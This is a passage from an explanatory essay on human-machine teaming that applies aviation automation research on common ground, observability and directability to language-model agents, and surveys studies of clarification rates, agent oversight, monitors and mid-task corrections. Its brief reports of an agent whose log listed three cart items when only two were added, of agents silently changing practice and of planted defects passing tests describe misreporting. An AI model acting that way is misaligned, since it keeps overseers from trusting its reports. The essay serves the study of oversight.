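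People often adapt to their colleagues without causing this trouble, partly because they mention the change. If the agent had told the programmer it would stop asking about tests, she could have objected or started checking them herself.

### The fundamental breakdown

Klein and colleagues think that losses of common ground are inevitable, and describe a pattern they met repeatedly. One party believes that another knows something. The other doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they are supposed to, so they don't ask. The first party takes the lack of a question as confirmation, and then misreads what the other does until something happens that makes no sense to one of them.

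One of their cases comes from a flight simulator, where researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing:

1. The crew saw the fuel reading fall, but a leak was so unlikely that they suspected the gauge.
2. The captain realised that a real leak would make one wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled. He asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?"
3. The aircraft was in fact handling badly. But the first officer was managing to keep it level, and he assumed that the others already knew about the leak. He took the question to be about whether he was coping, and said no.
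4. The captain took the answer as evidence that the gauge was faulty. The crew needed another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

This case differs slightly from the pattern because the captain did ask a question. A misunderstood answer, rather than the usual silence, left each man wrong about what the other knew. The captain thought the first officer knew why he was asking, and the first officer thought the captain knew about the leak.

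Klein and colleagues doubt that having people report back what they have understood would help much in general, because people tend to do so only when they are unsure, and then they could ask instead. They put more faith in explaining the purpose of a request. If the captain had said that a leak would make one wing light, the first officer would have known what to tell him.

The pattern comes from cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often such assumptions fail. People make them constantly, and Klein and colleagues accept that nobody could get anything done otherwise. Some are safer than others. To respond properly to a message, a person has to notice it, read it, understand it and act on it, so someone who acts on a message has probably read it. It is riskier to assume that someone has understood a message because they received it.

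Machines can cause the same breakdown. In another simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, pilots had programmed altitude limits for their approach when a controller moved them to a different runway. The limits still applied, but the system deleted them when the pilots entered the new runway. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. A human colleague would have kept the limits in mind. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what the system had done, and 12 of the other 14 couldn't recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

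### The photocopier

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied what happens when a machine has access to only part of what people do. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) examines pairs of people using a photocopier with an "expert help system", which displayed instructions for each step. Her later book *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* describes these as people's first encounters with the machine. Her transcripts have separate columns for the users' actions that the machine could detect, the actions it couldn't, what the machine displayed, and the designer's reason for displaying it.

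The photocopier usually couldn't detect most of what its users said and did. It could detect a selection on its screen or the closing of a cover, but it had no access to the users' conversation and couldn't tell whether there was a document on the glass. It treated the users' initial description of the job as their intention, and matched each action it detected to a plan for that job.

Two users wanted double-sided copies of a bound document. The machine's instructions were to make a loose copy of each page first and then feed those pages through. They made the loose copy, but the double-sided copies came out in the wrong order, so they tried again. They were still doing the same job, so they didn't change its description, and the machine displayed the instructions to start copying a bound document. They waited for it to go on "after it realizes that we've done all that". When nothing happened,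 they opened and closed part of the machine, hoping it would count the step as done. Eventually one of them suggested answering "no" to the question of whether the document was bound, and the other agreed that it was "not anymore".

At other times the machine seemed to understand more than it did. One user read that she needed an attachment, and as she began to ask where it was, the screen changed to a picture of it. The machine's internal processing had triggered the change, not her question.

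A few episodes can show how such trouble arises, but not how often. The users had no way to tell the photocopier that they had already made the loose copy. Someone using a language model could say so, which removes a large part of the problem, but only if she realises that the model needs to be told or the model asks.

### How often language models check

Omar Shaikh of Stanford University has led two studies of whether language models ask clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations between people, which covered emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements in both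 versions. On average, the model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain any of these. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8 per cent of their messages, compared with 0.6 per cent for the model.

Getting a model to ask more questions is easier than getting it to ask them at the right time. With a prompt changed to encourage grounding, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3 per cent of its emotional support messages, up from 10.8 per cent. The human supporters asked them in 27.9 per cent of their messages, often at different points from the model.

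*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares records of people's real conversations with OpenAI's models, including those behind Bing Chat, to conversations in which a person played the assistant. Another model did most of the labelling.

| Share of turns | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs a misunderstanding or rewords a request | about 23% | about 7% |
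| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The study's main finding is that models clarify a third as often as people do, but the people in that comparison are the models' users. People who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as the models, so the models' 2 per cent rate alone doesn't show that a model does this job worse than a person. The difference in follow-up questions is more informative. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Users also had much more to repair when the assistant was a model. However, the tasks differed between the sets of conversations, so they are hard to compare directly.

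Early trouble predicts later trouble. In one set of records, 12 per cent of users' opening messages were attempts to fix an earlier failure, such as rewording a request from a previous session. After such a message, the chance that the next one was also a fix rose to 30 per cent. In the Bing records, the figure rose from 8 to 32 per cent. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding. Some of the increase may reflect hard requests or users who are vague throughout. The comparison is also between second messages and first ones, and less has had time to go wrong before a first message.

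They then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening requests. A separate program had predicted whether each user would ask for more, correct the model, clarify or do none of these. A model scores a point if it asks a suitable question when one is needed, or if it just answers when none is needed. Seven models averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They were right 96 per cent of the time when no question was needed and 2 per cent of the time when one was. When the researchers used their prediction program to decide when a small model should ask, its score rose to 54 per cent.

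Part of that improvement comes from the test's design, since similar programs chose the test requests and gave the hints. The predictions were also only modestly better than chance on ordinary conversations. One request said to need clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would be happy with a direct answer. The newest models in either study date from early 2025, so these percentages may not describe current ones.

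### What a test should count

To separate grounding from memory, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes rating benchmarks from 0 to 2. A benchmark gets 1 if a model has to use information from earlier in the conversation. It gets 2 only if it scores whether the model establishes, maintains or repairs common ground. A model that remembers a user's nut allergy when it suggests dinner could pass a benchmark rated 1 without checking that it had understood the user.

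*Pardon?* (2026) tests repair directly by removing the crucial part of a spoken question and checking whether a speech model tries to answer anyway or asks for what is missing. The test stops after one turn, so it can't show whether the model would use the reply well.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws on experiments from the 1960s, in which people described unfamiliar patterns to each other over the telephone. Partners who have built up common ground need fewer words and fewer clarifications. RIFTS, by contrast, rewards models for asking more. The two are compatible if questions are frequent at the start and become rarer as the partners get used to each other. Testers would also have to measure success, because there are few clarifications when a model never asks anything or a user has given up.

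All these tests take place within a conversation or a single task. Lindley and colleagues focus more on work that lasts for weeks, where a plan stays in the files after people have stopped believing in it. They call how well collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes "coordination continuity". In their account, people and agents build a shared understanding and act on it, then their understandings diverge and they have to rebuild it. They cite a 2026 experiment in which giving agents files of background information raised costs and generally didn't improve success. Outdated files are only one possible reason.

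Their own evidence comes from two teams and their group's experiments with agents. They interviewed and observed four members of one of the teams, a scientific team, between March and June 2026. They say the cases only illustrate the framework, which nobody has yet tested on new work. A simple test would be to change a plan between two sessions, leave the old version in the files, and see whether the agent asks which one applies.

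### Can a machine without beliefs share ground?

*Common Ground in Pragmatics*, an encyclopedia entry, advises readers to treat "mutual belief" and "common ground" as synonyms. If they are synonyms and a language model has no beliefs, it can't have common ground with anyone. The computer scientist William Clancey made a related objection to talk of teamwork with machines. He argued that real collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project, and he preferred to call software agents assistants. Klein and colleagues had some sympathy with this objection but kept the vocabulary of teamwork because they thought it might help designers prevent surprises.

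People who study language models usually reply with a functional definition. Lindley and colleagues use "understands" to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) likewise use "grounding" to describe how an interaction goes, and say that this doesn't imply genuine understanding. On this view, the programmer and her agent share common ground about the abandoned half of the plan if the agent leaves that half alone, asks when a new request seems to revive it, and does the same next week. She can check all of this without deciding whether the agent believes anything.

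This is enough for design, but it changes what she should accept as evidence. *Contributing to Discourse* points out that even people talking to each other can differ in what they assume is common ground. A colleague's "I see" is usually a fair sign that the assumptions match. But in the 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues found that language models produced too many acknowledgements while their users were correcting them. The programmer should therefore give little weight to an agent's statement that it understands, and look at what it does next.

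## Observability

To judge her agent by its actions, a programmer has to be able to see them. Christoffersen and Woods used "observability" to mean a view of the machine's present and future actions "relative to the state of the process". For example, "wheel 15 degrees left" only describes what the autopilot is doing. It becomes a sign of trouble when the pilot also knows that the aircraft is flying straight, which normally takes almost no wheel.

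### Why having the data is not enough

The crew of Flight 006 had the data, since the wheel turned in front of them. Woods and Sarter distinguish observability from data availability, which only means the data are present somewhere. Observability depends on how much mental work it takes to understand the data, so it varies with who is looking and what else is going on. A pilot might easily read the angle of the wheel with nothing else to do, but miss it while dealing with a dead engine.

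Woods and Sarter's example of a poor display was the set of labels on the main flight display that names the autopilot's current modes. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Telling pilots to look harder generally doesn't work, because so much else in a cockpit is changing, and Woods and Sarter doubted that small improvements to the labels would help much either. They asked for displays that draw attention to events and changes, show what should happen next and when, and let pilots spot something abnormal at a glance without reading and combining separate figures. They considered the moving map, which shows the aircraft on its planned route, a successful example. They thought an equivalent for climbs and descents was badly needed but much harder to design.

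The same demands apply to a coding agent. A log of 400 commands in order contains everything the agent did, but the programmer has to interpret it herself. A better display might mark where the agent departed from its plan, list its next steps, and show the project's files in a grid where unopened ones stand out. Then she might notice that the agent never opened the payments folder, even if she was checking something else. For Woods and Sarter, the critical test of observability is whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting.

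### Transparency, explanations and logs

In experiments with AI, transparency usually means the information a machine provides about its plans, reasons and confidence. An agent that publishes a complete log is transparent in this sense, but it isn't very observable if nobody can find the wrong step in it. People can also follow some machines that provide no such information, such as a robot lawnmower, because they can see where it has been by looking at the grass.

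Explainability concerns why a machine produced a particular output. On Flight 006, the autopilot turned the wheel left because the aircraft tended to roll right. That simple explanation would have been less useful to the crew than an indication of how close the autopilot was to its limit.

Control theory has an older and stricter definition of observability. A system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state by recording its outputs over time. For example, an engineer can calculate a car's speed from a record of its position, but can't calculate its position from a record of its speed alone. If a linear system has *n* state variables, a matrix *A* that describes how the state changes and a matrix *C* that describes what the sensors measure, it is observable when the matrix made by stacking *C*, *CA* and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*. The car's state has two variables,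 position and speed. Measuring position gives rank 2, so the car is observable, while measuring only speed gives rank 1, so it isn't. The test assumes perfect calculation, so an aircraft can pass it even if the crew doesn't notice what the aircraft is doing.

Software engineers use "observability" mostly for tools that collect, search and plot signals from running programs. The blog post *The perils of outcome-based analysis* points out that such tools are only a platform. The quality of what is built on them depends on how well the builders understand the system and the people who will read the screens, and the result should cover everything from the system's purpose to low-level details. *How to Make Your Automation a Better Team Player*, by the engineer Laura Nolan (2023), is also close to Woods's meaning. Nolan recommends summaries that operators can expand for details, explanations of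 every automated action and clear statements of limits. She also warns against strongly suggesting the cause of a problem, presumably because an operator under pressure may stop looking for other causes.

### Ice on one wing

Automation that silently compensates for a problem is among the hardest to make observable, because it keeps the process looking normal. Woods and Sarter give engine trouble and icing as examples. Suppose ice builds up on an aircraft's right wing and reduces its lift. The autopilot turns the wheel to the left to keep the wings level, and turns it further as the ice thickens. The crew sees a level aircraft until the autopilot cannot turn the wheel any further, and then the right wing drops.

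A designer might add an alarm that sounds when the wheel passes a fixed angle. Suppose, using the invented numbers in the table below, that the autopilot can apply at most 20 degrees and the ice uses that up in 12 minutes. An alarm set at 18 degrees would sound about 40 seconds before the limit. One set at 8 degrees would give the crew about five minutes, but on any rough day gusts would repeatedly push the wheel past 8 degrees for a second or two, and the crew would learn to ignore the alarm. The alarm uses only the wheel's present angle, and either a passing gust or lasting ice could bring the wheel to 10 degrees.

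A display of remaining control margin would use more information. It would average the wheel's angle to filter out the effect of gusts, subtract that average from the limit to get the margin, and divide the margin by the rate at which the crew is losing it to estimate the time left.

| Minutes of icing | Steady wheel angle | Margin left | Time to limit at the latest rate | What the crew would see or hear |
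|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 20° | none | A marker at the centre of a scale |
| 5 | 5° | 15° | 15 min | The marker has drifted left, with a trail showing its movement |
| 8 | 10° | 10° | 6 min | A short message that keeping the wings level is taking more and more wheel |
| 10 | 14° | 6° | 3 min | The scale turns amber and a chime sounds |
| 11 | 17° | 3° | 1 min | A spoken warning to hold the wheel left and take over |
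| 12 | 20° | 0° | 0 | The limit, by which time a pilot should be flying by hand |

This follows Woods and Sarter's advice to raise the level of feedback in stages. A good co-pilot would do roughly the same, and might mention the extra effort at eight minutes and insist at eleven. The margin also makes the handover safer, because a pilot who knows that the autopilot is holding 17 degrees of left wheel can hold the wheel there before switching the autopilot off. On Flight 006, the wheel went back to centre instead.

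The display's early estimates are too optimistic because the ice builds up faster over time. At five minutes, it predicts that the crew has another 15 minutes when they have seven. Averaging also causes a delay. A 30-second average lags about 15 seconds behind a steady change. On Flight 006, where the wheel went from about 7 to 20 degrees in about 40 seconds, the display would have read about 5 degrees low by the end. A shorter average would react faster, but also to more gusts. The designer therefore still has to choose between warning too early and too late, though with better information.

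A crude alarm can also be much better than nothing. On Flight 006, an alarm at 20 degrees would have sounded more than a minute and a half before the aircraft was leaning 64 degrees to the right. Woods and Sarter's objection is strongest when designers add one such alarm after every incident. Each alarm makes sense on its own, but during an emergency several go off at once and the crew has to work out which one matters.

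### What pilots missed

Much of Woods and Sarter's argument came from studies of the Airbus A320, which had some of the most advanced automation of any airliner in the 1990s. They collected pilots' accounts of surprises and ran full-mission simulations, in which crews fly a whole trip with realistic problems. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, report that pilots still made mode errors, meaning actions that would have been right if the automation had been in a different mode. Pilots also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the A320's systems acted more independently and were more tightly linked. For example, altitude limits vanished when pilots entered a new runway.

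Woods and Sarter concluded that crews mostly discovered these problems from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. For instance, the aircraft would fly past the point where it should have started descending, or fail to level off at the chosen altitude. By then the crew might not have enough time to recover.

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, had 12 airline pilots fly simulated approaches in a mode that holds a chosen descent angle. On one approach, an experimenter secretly switched to a mode that controls descent rate instead, and the aircraft began to sink rapidly. Ten of the 12 pilots didn't detect the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off its intended path. They had conventional instruments and a head-up display, and their task included monitoring the approach.

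Simulations like these can't show how often such trouble arises on ordinary flights, because the experimenters set it up. *Automation surprise*, a later survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found that pilots averaged about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises it reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. This suggests that pilots usually recover in time, although a survey can count only the surprises that pilots eventually noticed.

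The A320 studies date from the 1990s, and today's pilots may know the aircraft's automation better. The more lasting result is that experienced, motivated people can miss a change on a screen in front of them, so the fact that information was available is very little evidence that anyone could use it.

### Showing plans, reasons and uncertainty

Military robotics researchers tested what happens when a machine gives more information about itself. They often used a model that applies Endsley's three steps of situation awareness to an agent. The agent first shows its plan, then adds its reasoning, and finally adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

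In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct a group of uncrewed vehicles with the help of an agent that recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At each level, outside information, such as the commander's intent, made the agent's first choice wrong in three of the eight missions. To do better than always accepting the first choice, participants had to notice when it conflicted with this information, which would be easier if they could see what the agent had considered.

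Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time didn't. Earlier research had found that these benefits came with more work and slower responses. Two related projects had similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers interfaces for a ground robot working with infantry and for an agent managing a team of vehicles. As transparency increased, people and agents performed better together, and people's trust better matched how far the agent could be trusted. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) also found, in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, that transparency need not increase workload, although telling people about the agent's uncertainty didn't raise their trust further. That isn't necessarily a failure, since information about uncertainty should sometimes lower trust.

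These results don't transfer easily to current software agents. People have a strong reason to check an agent that is wrong three times in eight, and they get plenty of practice at finding its mistakes. They have much less reason to check a coding agent that is wrong once in fifty tasks, and they get much less practice. The recommendations were also short, and participants had to choose between two plans, whereas a person who comes back to a coding agent after several hours has much more to read and no short list of alternatives.

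### Reading an agent's record

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers oversee software agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results. Agent-written code is difficult to review, so some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Their first 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, found this record long and repetitive, and missed errors in it. Excluding attempts that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten attempts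 at collecting recipes and ten of 12 attempts at working out the savings from an aquarium's annual pass. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The participant believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log reported the agent's activity but not how it related to the state of the process, a part of Christoffersen and Woods's definition that is easy to overlook.

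In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. The team then built an interface that showed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65) but weren't clearly more accurate (g = 0.18). Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). This rise in confidence is worrying, and across the studies people often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

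Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separated errors with a visible symptom from errors without one. Each of their 36 participants completed several programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective but able to pass them. Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed those that passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

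Similarly, the pilots noticed a wrong mode only when the aircraft did something odd. The developers' habit of relying on tests fails for silent defects, which are the ones the tests don't catch. In the same group's interviews with 12 regular AI users, one recalled that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. People who wait for such a reminder will check carefully after an obvious failure but have no reason to after a silent one.

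Another approach is to have a monitor search the record first. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as filling a gap in the instructions with its own assumption. The test also covers whether monitors can point to the evidence so that the user can check it. This could save the programmer from reading 400 commands, but if she looks only at what the monitor picks out, she won't see any choices it missed.

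### Can people see too much?

The evidence partly supports two objections to observability. The first is that more information overloads people. Woods and Sarter accept a version of this, which they call the escalation principle. As trouble worsens or the pace increases, people have to monitor, communicate and take in more, so an interface that is slightly awkward on a quiet day becomes a serious burden in an emergency. Mercado and colleagues found no extra workload, but their participants had to judge only two plans for each mission. The browser agent's long record is closer to what Woods and Sarter feared.

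The other objection is that visible activity makes people trust a machine more than it deserves. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) compared four transparency modes for people working with robots. Trust differed between the modes (p = 0.005), but the experiment detected no difference in performance (p = 0.206). This shows that a rise in trust isn't evidence of a better display, though it doesn't prove that performance was the same. The results for missed errors with the browser agent are more troubling, since those participants became more confident in wrong answers.

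Observability means what people can actually take in, so a display that overwhelms or misleads them doesn't make a machine observable. Defenders of observability could use this definition to explain away any bad result, so it is useful only if it leads to a prediction about a particular display before anyone tries it. Experimenters could plant errors in an agent's work, including some that participants have no particular reason to look for, and measure how many they catch, how long they take and how confident they are about the ones they miss. On these measures, the interface built by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues was better on speed and worse on confidence, and its effect on accuracy was uncertain.

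The silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted are a harder test, because even a perfect display of the agent's activity might show only a sensible plan, tidy edits and passing checks. To find the defect, the programmer needs to see what the finished program does, for instance by running it on a case whose answer she already knows.

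## Directability

People gain little from seeing what a machine is doing if they can't change it. The captain of Flight 006 wanted only to lower the nose faster, but when he switched off the autopilot he also had to keep the wings level himself.

Directability means being able to reassess and modify what a machine is doing as conditions change, and to do so "fluently", as Christoffersen and Woods put it. People depend on observability to reassess the machine's work, and they can then adjust it slightly without stopping the machine.

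### What an off switch costs

A person who can only accept the machine's course or take over everything has to take over even to make a small correction. She will therefore put up with any mistake that causes less trouble than taking over would. Suppose a coding agent makes four choices in an afternoon that the programmer dislikes, and each will take her 15 minutes to fix later. She would need 90 minutes to take over, because she would have to work out how far the agent had got and finish the job by hand. She notices each mistake as it happens but lets the agent continue, because fixing all four at the end takes only an hour. If she could correct each one with a two-minute message, she would spend eight minutes.

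People still need the off switch, for times when a machine is doing serious harm and nobody can wait to find out why.

### Four ways to redirect a machine

Suppose a passenger falls ill on an airliner, and a dispatcher on the ground uses a planning program to find somewhere to land. She could direct the program in four ways, from the least specific to the most.

| Form | What the dispatcher does | What the program still decides |
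|---|---|---|
| Stating a goal | Puts reaching a hospital quickly ahead of saving fuel | The airport, the route and the altitudes |
| Setting a limit by policy | Rules out any route within 20 miles of a thunderstorm, on this flight and later ones | Everything inside the limit |
| Editing the plan | Keeps the proposed airport but sends the aircraft north of the storm instead of south | The details of each leg |
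| Adjusting a single step | Has the aircraft start its descent five minutes later | Nothing about that step, though the rest of the plan stands |

Stating a goal takes little effort, and the program may find an airport she hadn't thought of, but it may also pick one whose nearest hospital can't treat the passenger. Adjusting a single step gives her exactly what she asked for, but she has to know the details and may have to adjust it again when the weather changes. If the storm drifts north, her goal and her limit still make sense, but her edit now sends the aircraft towards the storm. The forms of direction a job requires depend on what the person and the machine must provide each other.

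Klein, Woods and their co-authors were particularly interested in policies, because a policy regulates a machine without anyone rewriting its code or relying on its cooperation. For example, withdrawing a coding agent's password to the customer database keeps it out even if it ignores an instruction to leave the database alone, so the programmer has one less thing to watch. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system with "action guards", which make the agent wait for approval before certain actions. Four of the 12 people who tried it said that with the guards in place they could get on with something else, which would make the agent's slowness less of a problem.

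Designers can also give users different forms of control at successive stages of a task. The assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) first lets users edit its plan for a task such as preparing an itinerary, then involves them as it carries out each step in order.

### Thirty pilots and four storms

Giving people more ways to direct a machine doesn't guarantee better decisions. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, had 30 airline pilots reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about three hours on the experiment, half of it in training, and worked through the same four cases with one of three tools. Ten pilots used each tool:

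- With the sketching tool, they drew a route on a map one leg at a time, and the program worked out the altitudes, arrival time and fuel.
- With the constraints tool, they could also set the worst turbulence and rain they would accept and have the program find the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic tool did all of this, and it also suggested a route of its own, free of predicted turbulence and rain, as soon as it detected a problem.

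In the third case, the program suggested a bad route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might well have grown together. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic tool chose this route, compared with three who had the constraints tool and one who had only the sketching tool. Layton and colleagues concluded that a design could induce 40 per cent of pilots to select a poor plan. This conclusion is too strong, because one pilot found the same route without any suggestion. Even if the tools made no difference, groups of ten would show a gap at least as large as four against one about 30 per cent of the time.

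The first case gives firmer evidence that suggestions change what pilots consider. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the program took the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six others stayed further away. To draw the route leg by leg, the sketchers had to zoom in on the point where they might turn south, where they saw how near the storm was. Some then wondered whether the forecast might be wrong. The other pilots mostly looked at a finished route on the national map and thought it seemed fine. Every route was acceptable that time, so the sketchers' extra caution had no clear benefit.

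Sketching also led to some inefficient routes. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. In the third, one sketcher flew all the way around the storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than a reasonable western route would have.

The pilots with the automatic tool could redirect it in all the ways open to the others, and they did. In the third case, nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route in detail. Several produced the western route, rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence in its last third, and returned to the program's suggestion without examining it as critically. They had no trouble directing the program, but they compared the alternatives badly. Layton and colleagues suggested that the program offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would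 have to look at the weather to choose. They also warned that pilots might then overlook a better route that the program had missed.

### NASA's adjustable planner

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a planner that people could direct mainly by changing its priorities. Four dispatchers and two pilots each monitored up to 30 simulated aircraft from a ground station. When something went wrong, they selected one of 13 "plays", such as a medical emergency, and the planner ranked the airports where the aircraft could land. Each play had preset weights for factors such as fuel, distance and medical care.

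Each participant worked one 50-minute session with teamwork features and one without. The features were a table of the factors behind each recommendation, sliders for changing the weights, and an electronic checklist that divided the tasks between the person and the automation. Without them, participants still got the ranking but had to use a paper checklist.

All six preferred the version with the features. They were also more confident that they had chosen appropriate airports, averaging 7.8 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.3 (p = 0.01). They rated the planner's recommendations as more acceptable too, though that difference could have been due to chance.

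Not all of this can be credited to directability, because the sliders came together with the table and the checklist, and a dispatcher may feel more confident simply because she can see why the planner prefers one airport to another. How people rated and used the sliders bears more directly on directability. They rated the weights 8.3 out of 9 for usefulness in deciding where to divert. Strybel, Keeler and colleagues report in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* that five of the same six people adjusted the weight on distance when a fire broke out in a lavatory. Two changed weights when the weather worsened at an airport, one did so for a fire in a wheel well, and one for a medical emergency.

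So people used the sliders when they disagreed with the presets and mostly left them alone otherwise. If five people out of six change the same setting, the preset is probably wrong, and the designer should fix it. Each change of flight plan took 101 seconds on average with the features and 64 without them. Some of the extra time presumably went on reading the table. Strybel and colleagues leave open whether the extra time led to better diversions, which matters in an emergency such as a fire on board.

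To isolate the effect of directability, an experimenter could give every participant the table and the checklist but lock the sliders for half the sessions. Experienced dispatchers could then grade the diversions without knowing whether the sliders had been locked.

### Correcting a software agent

A user can give a language-model agent any of the four kinds of direction in ordinary language, but the agent may not act on it properly. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents built on six models during 165 tasks on test websites. The interruptions added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, usually after 60 per cent of the expected number of actions. A language model wrote the messages, and the researchers checked them.

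The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55 per cent of the tasks within 30 actions of receiving an added requirement. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23 per cent. Most of the successes came within ten actions. When Opus received three updates during a task, it succeeded 42 per cent of the time.

An agent has to apply a user's correction to the work it has already done. In one task, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip would start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the search form and reported times for the wrong trip. In the correct run, it updated the form and recalculated the route.

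The baseline in this experiment was an agent that never received the update, so the results show that agents make some use of corrections, but not how much worse they do than an agent that had all the information from the start. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

A correction can also take effect too late. In one run in *Task-State Governance* (2026), a user added a question about overtime while an agent was sending messages in a simulated app. The agent included the question only after finishing every step of its original plan. The delay did no harm, but an instruction not to send the messages would have taken effect too late to stop them. Interrupting a model or changing the problem while it is still reasoning can also severely reduce its performance, according to *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), as cited by Zou and colleagues.

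Zou and colleagues simulated their users, so they couldn't measure how much work the corrections took. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 people at a research laboratory as they repaired faulty plans for a group of agents. Each person worked on eight questions in a session of 70 to 171 minutes. For half the questions, they could comment on the whole plan in a chat or edit it by hand. For the other half, they could also comment on a selected part, or have a language model merge or split steps.

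Comments on a selected part reduced the number of messages people needed, and the merging and splitting tools took less mental effort than editing by hand. But the plans were slightly better with the basic tools. Participants considered commenting on the whole plan easy but risky, because the model might break something that already worked. Editing by hand gave them the most control and took the most effort. Later in the session, as they tired, they tended to accept plausible results without checking them.

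He and colleagues tested the model on plans they had deliberately broken and found a drawback to commenting on one part of a plan rather than all of it. With arithmetic problems, rewriting the whole plan led to the right answer 84 per cent of the time. Rewriting only the selected part did so 55 per cent of the time, or 66 per cent when the model was also given the rest of the plan. The local rewrites left the other steps untouched and nearly always connected to them properly, but they usually strayed further from the correct structure than full rewrites did. Most of the lost accuracy came from repairs that added a missing step or merged steps that ran in parallel. When a step only needed rewording, the local rewrite did slightly better. A designer could therefore let people reword a single step locally, but have the program rewrite the whole plan when they add a step.

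All this work can discourage people from correcting an agent at all. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026), a study of people and agents sharing a creative workspace, four participants who had their own work to do felt that correcting the agent was a burden. The programmer with four small mistakes would face the same burden if each message took her 20 minutes to write and check.

### When the person is wrong

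Pilots can direct an aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. Many modern airliners therefore have flight envelope protection, software that prevents pilots' commands from taking the aircraft beyond certain limits. With this protection, a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets about as much lift as the wings can give without stalling.

When software limits what a pilot can do, the aircraft is still being directed, partly by its designers. They set a policy years ago, and the pilot is trying to adjust a single step now. The policy should take precedence if the designers could foresee everything relevant and the pilot has no time to think. That is usually true of stalls, because a wing stalls whatever the pilot's reasons for pulling back on the controls. It is less true of a limit that protects the airframe from strain, since a pilot about to hit a mountain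 would rather damage the aircraft than crash. The software also depends on its sensors. If they wrongly indicate a stall, it may push the nose down against the commands of a pilot who can see that nothing is wrong.

A compromise is to let pilots override a limit with extra effort. Pilots of the Boeing 777 can exceed some limits by using more force on the controls, while Airbus airliners normally enforce theirs. The added resistance catches most accidental commands and still allows deliberate ones. A coding agent could similarly ask for confirmation before deleting the only copy of a folder, but rename a variable without asking. If it asked about everything, the programmer would soon approve its requests without reading them. Layton and colleagues proposed a milder measure for pilots, a warning when a route might pass too close to a developing storm.

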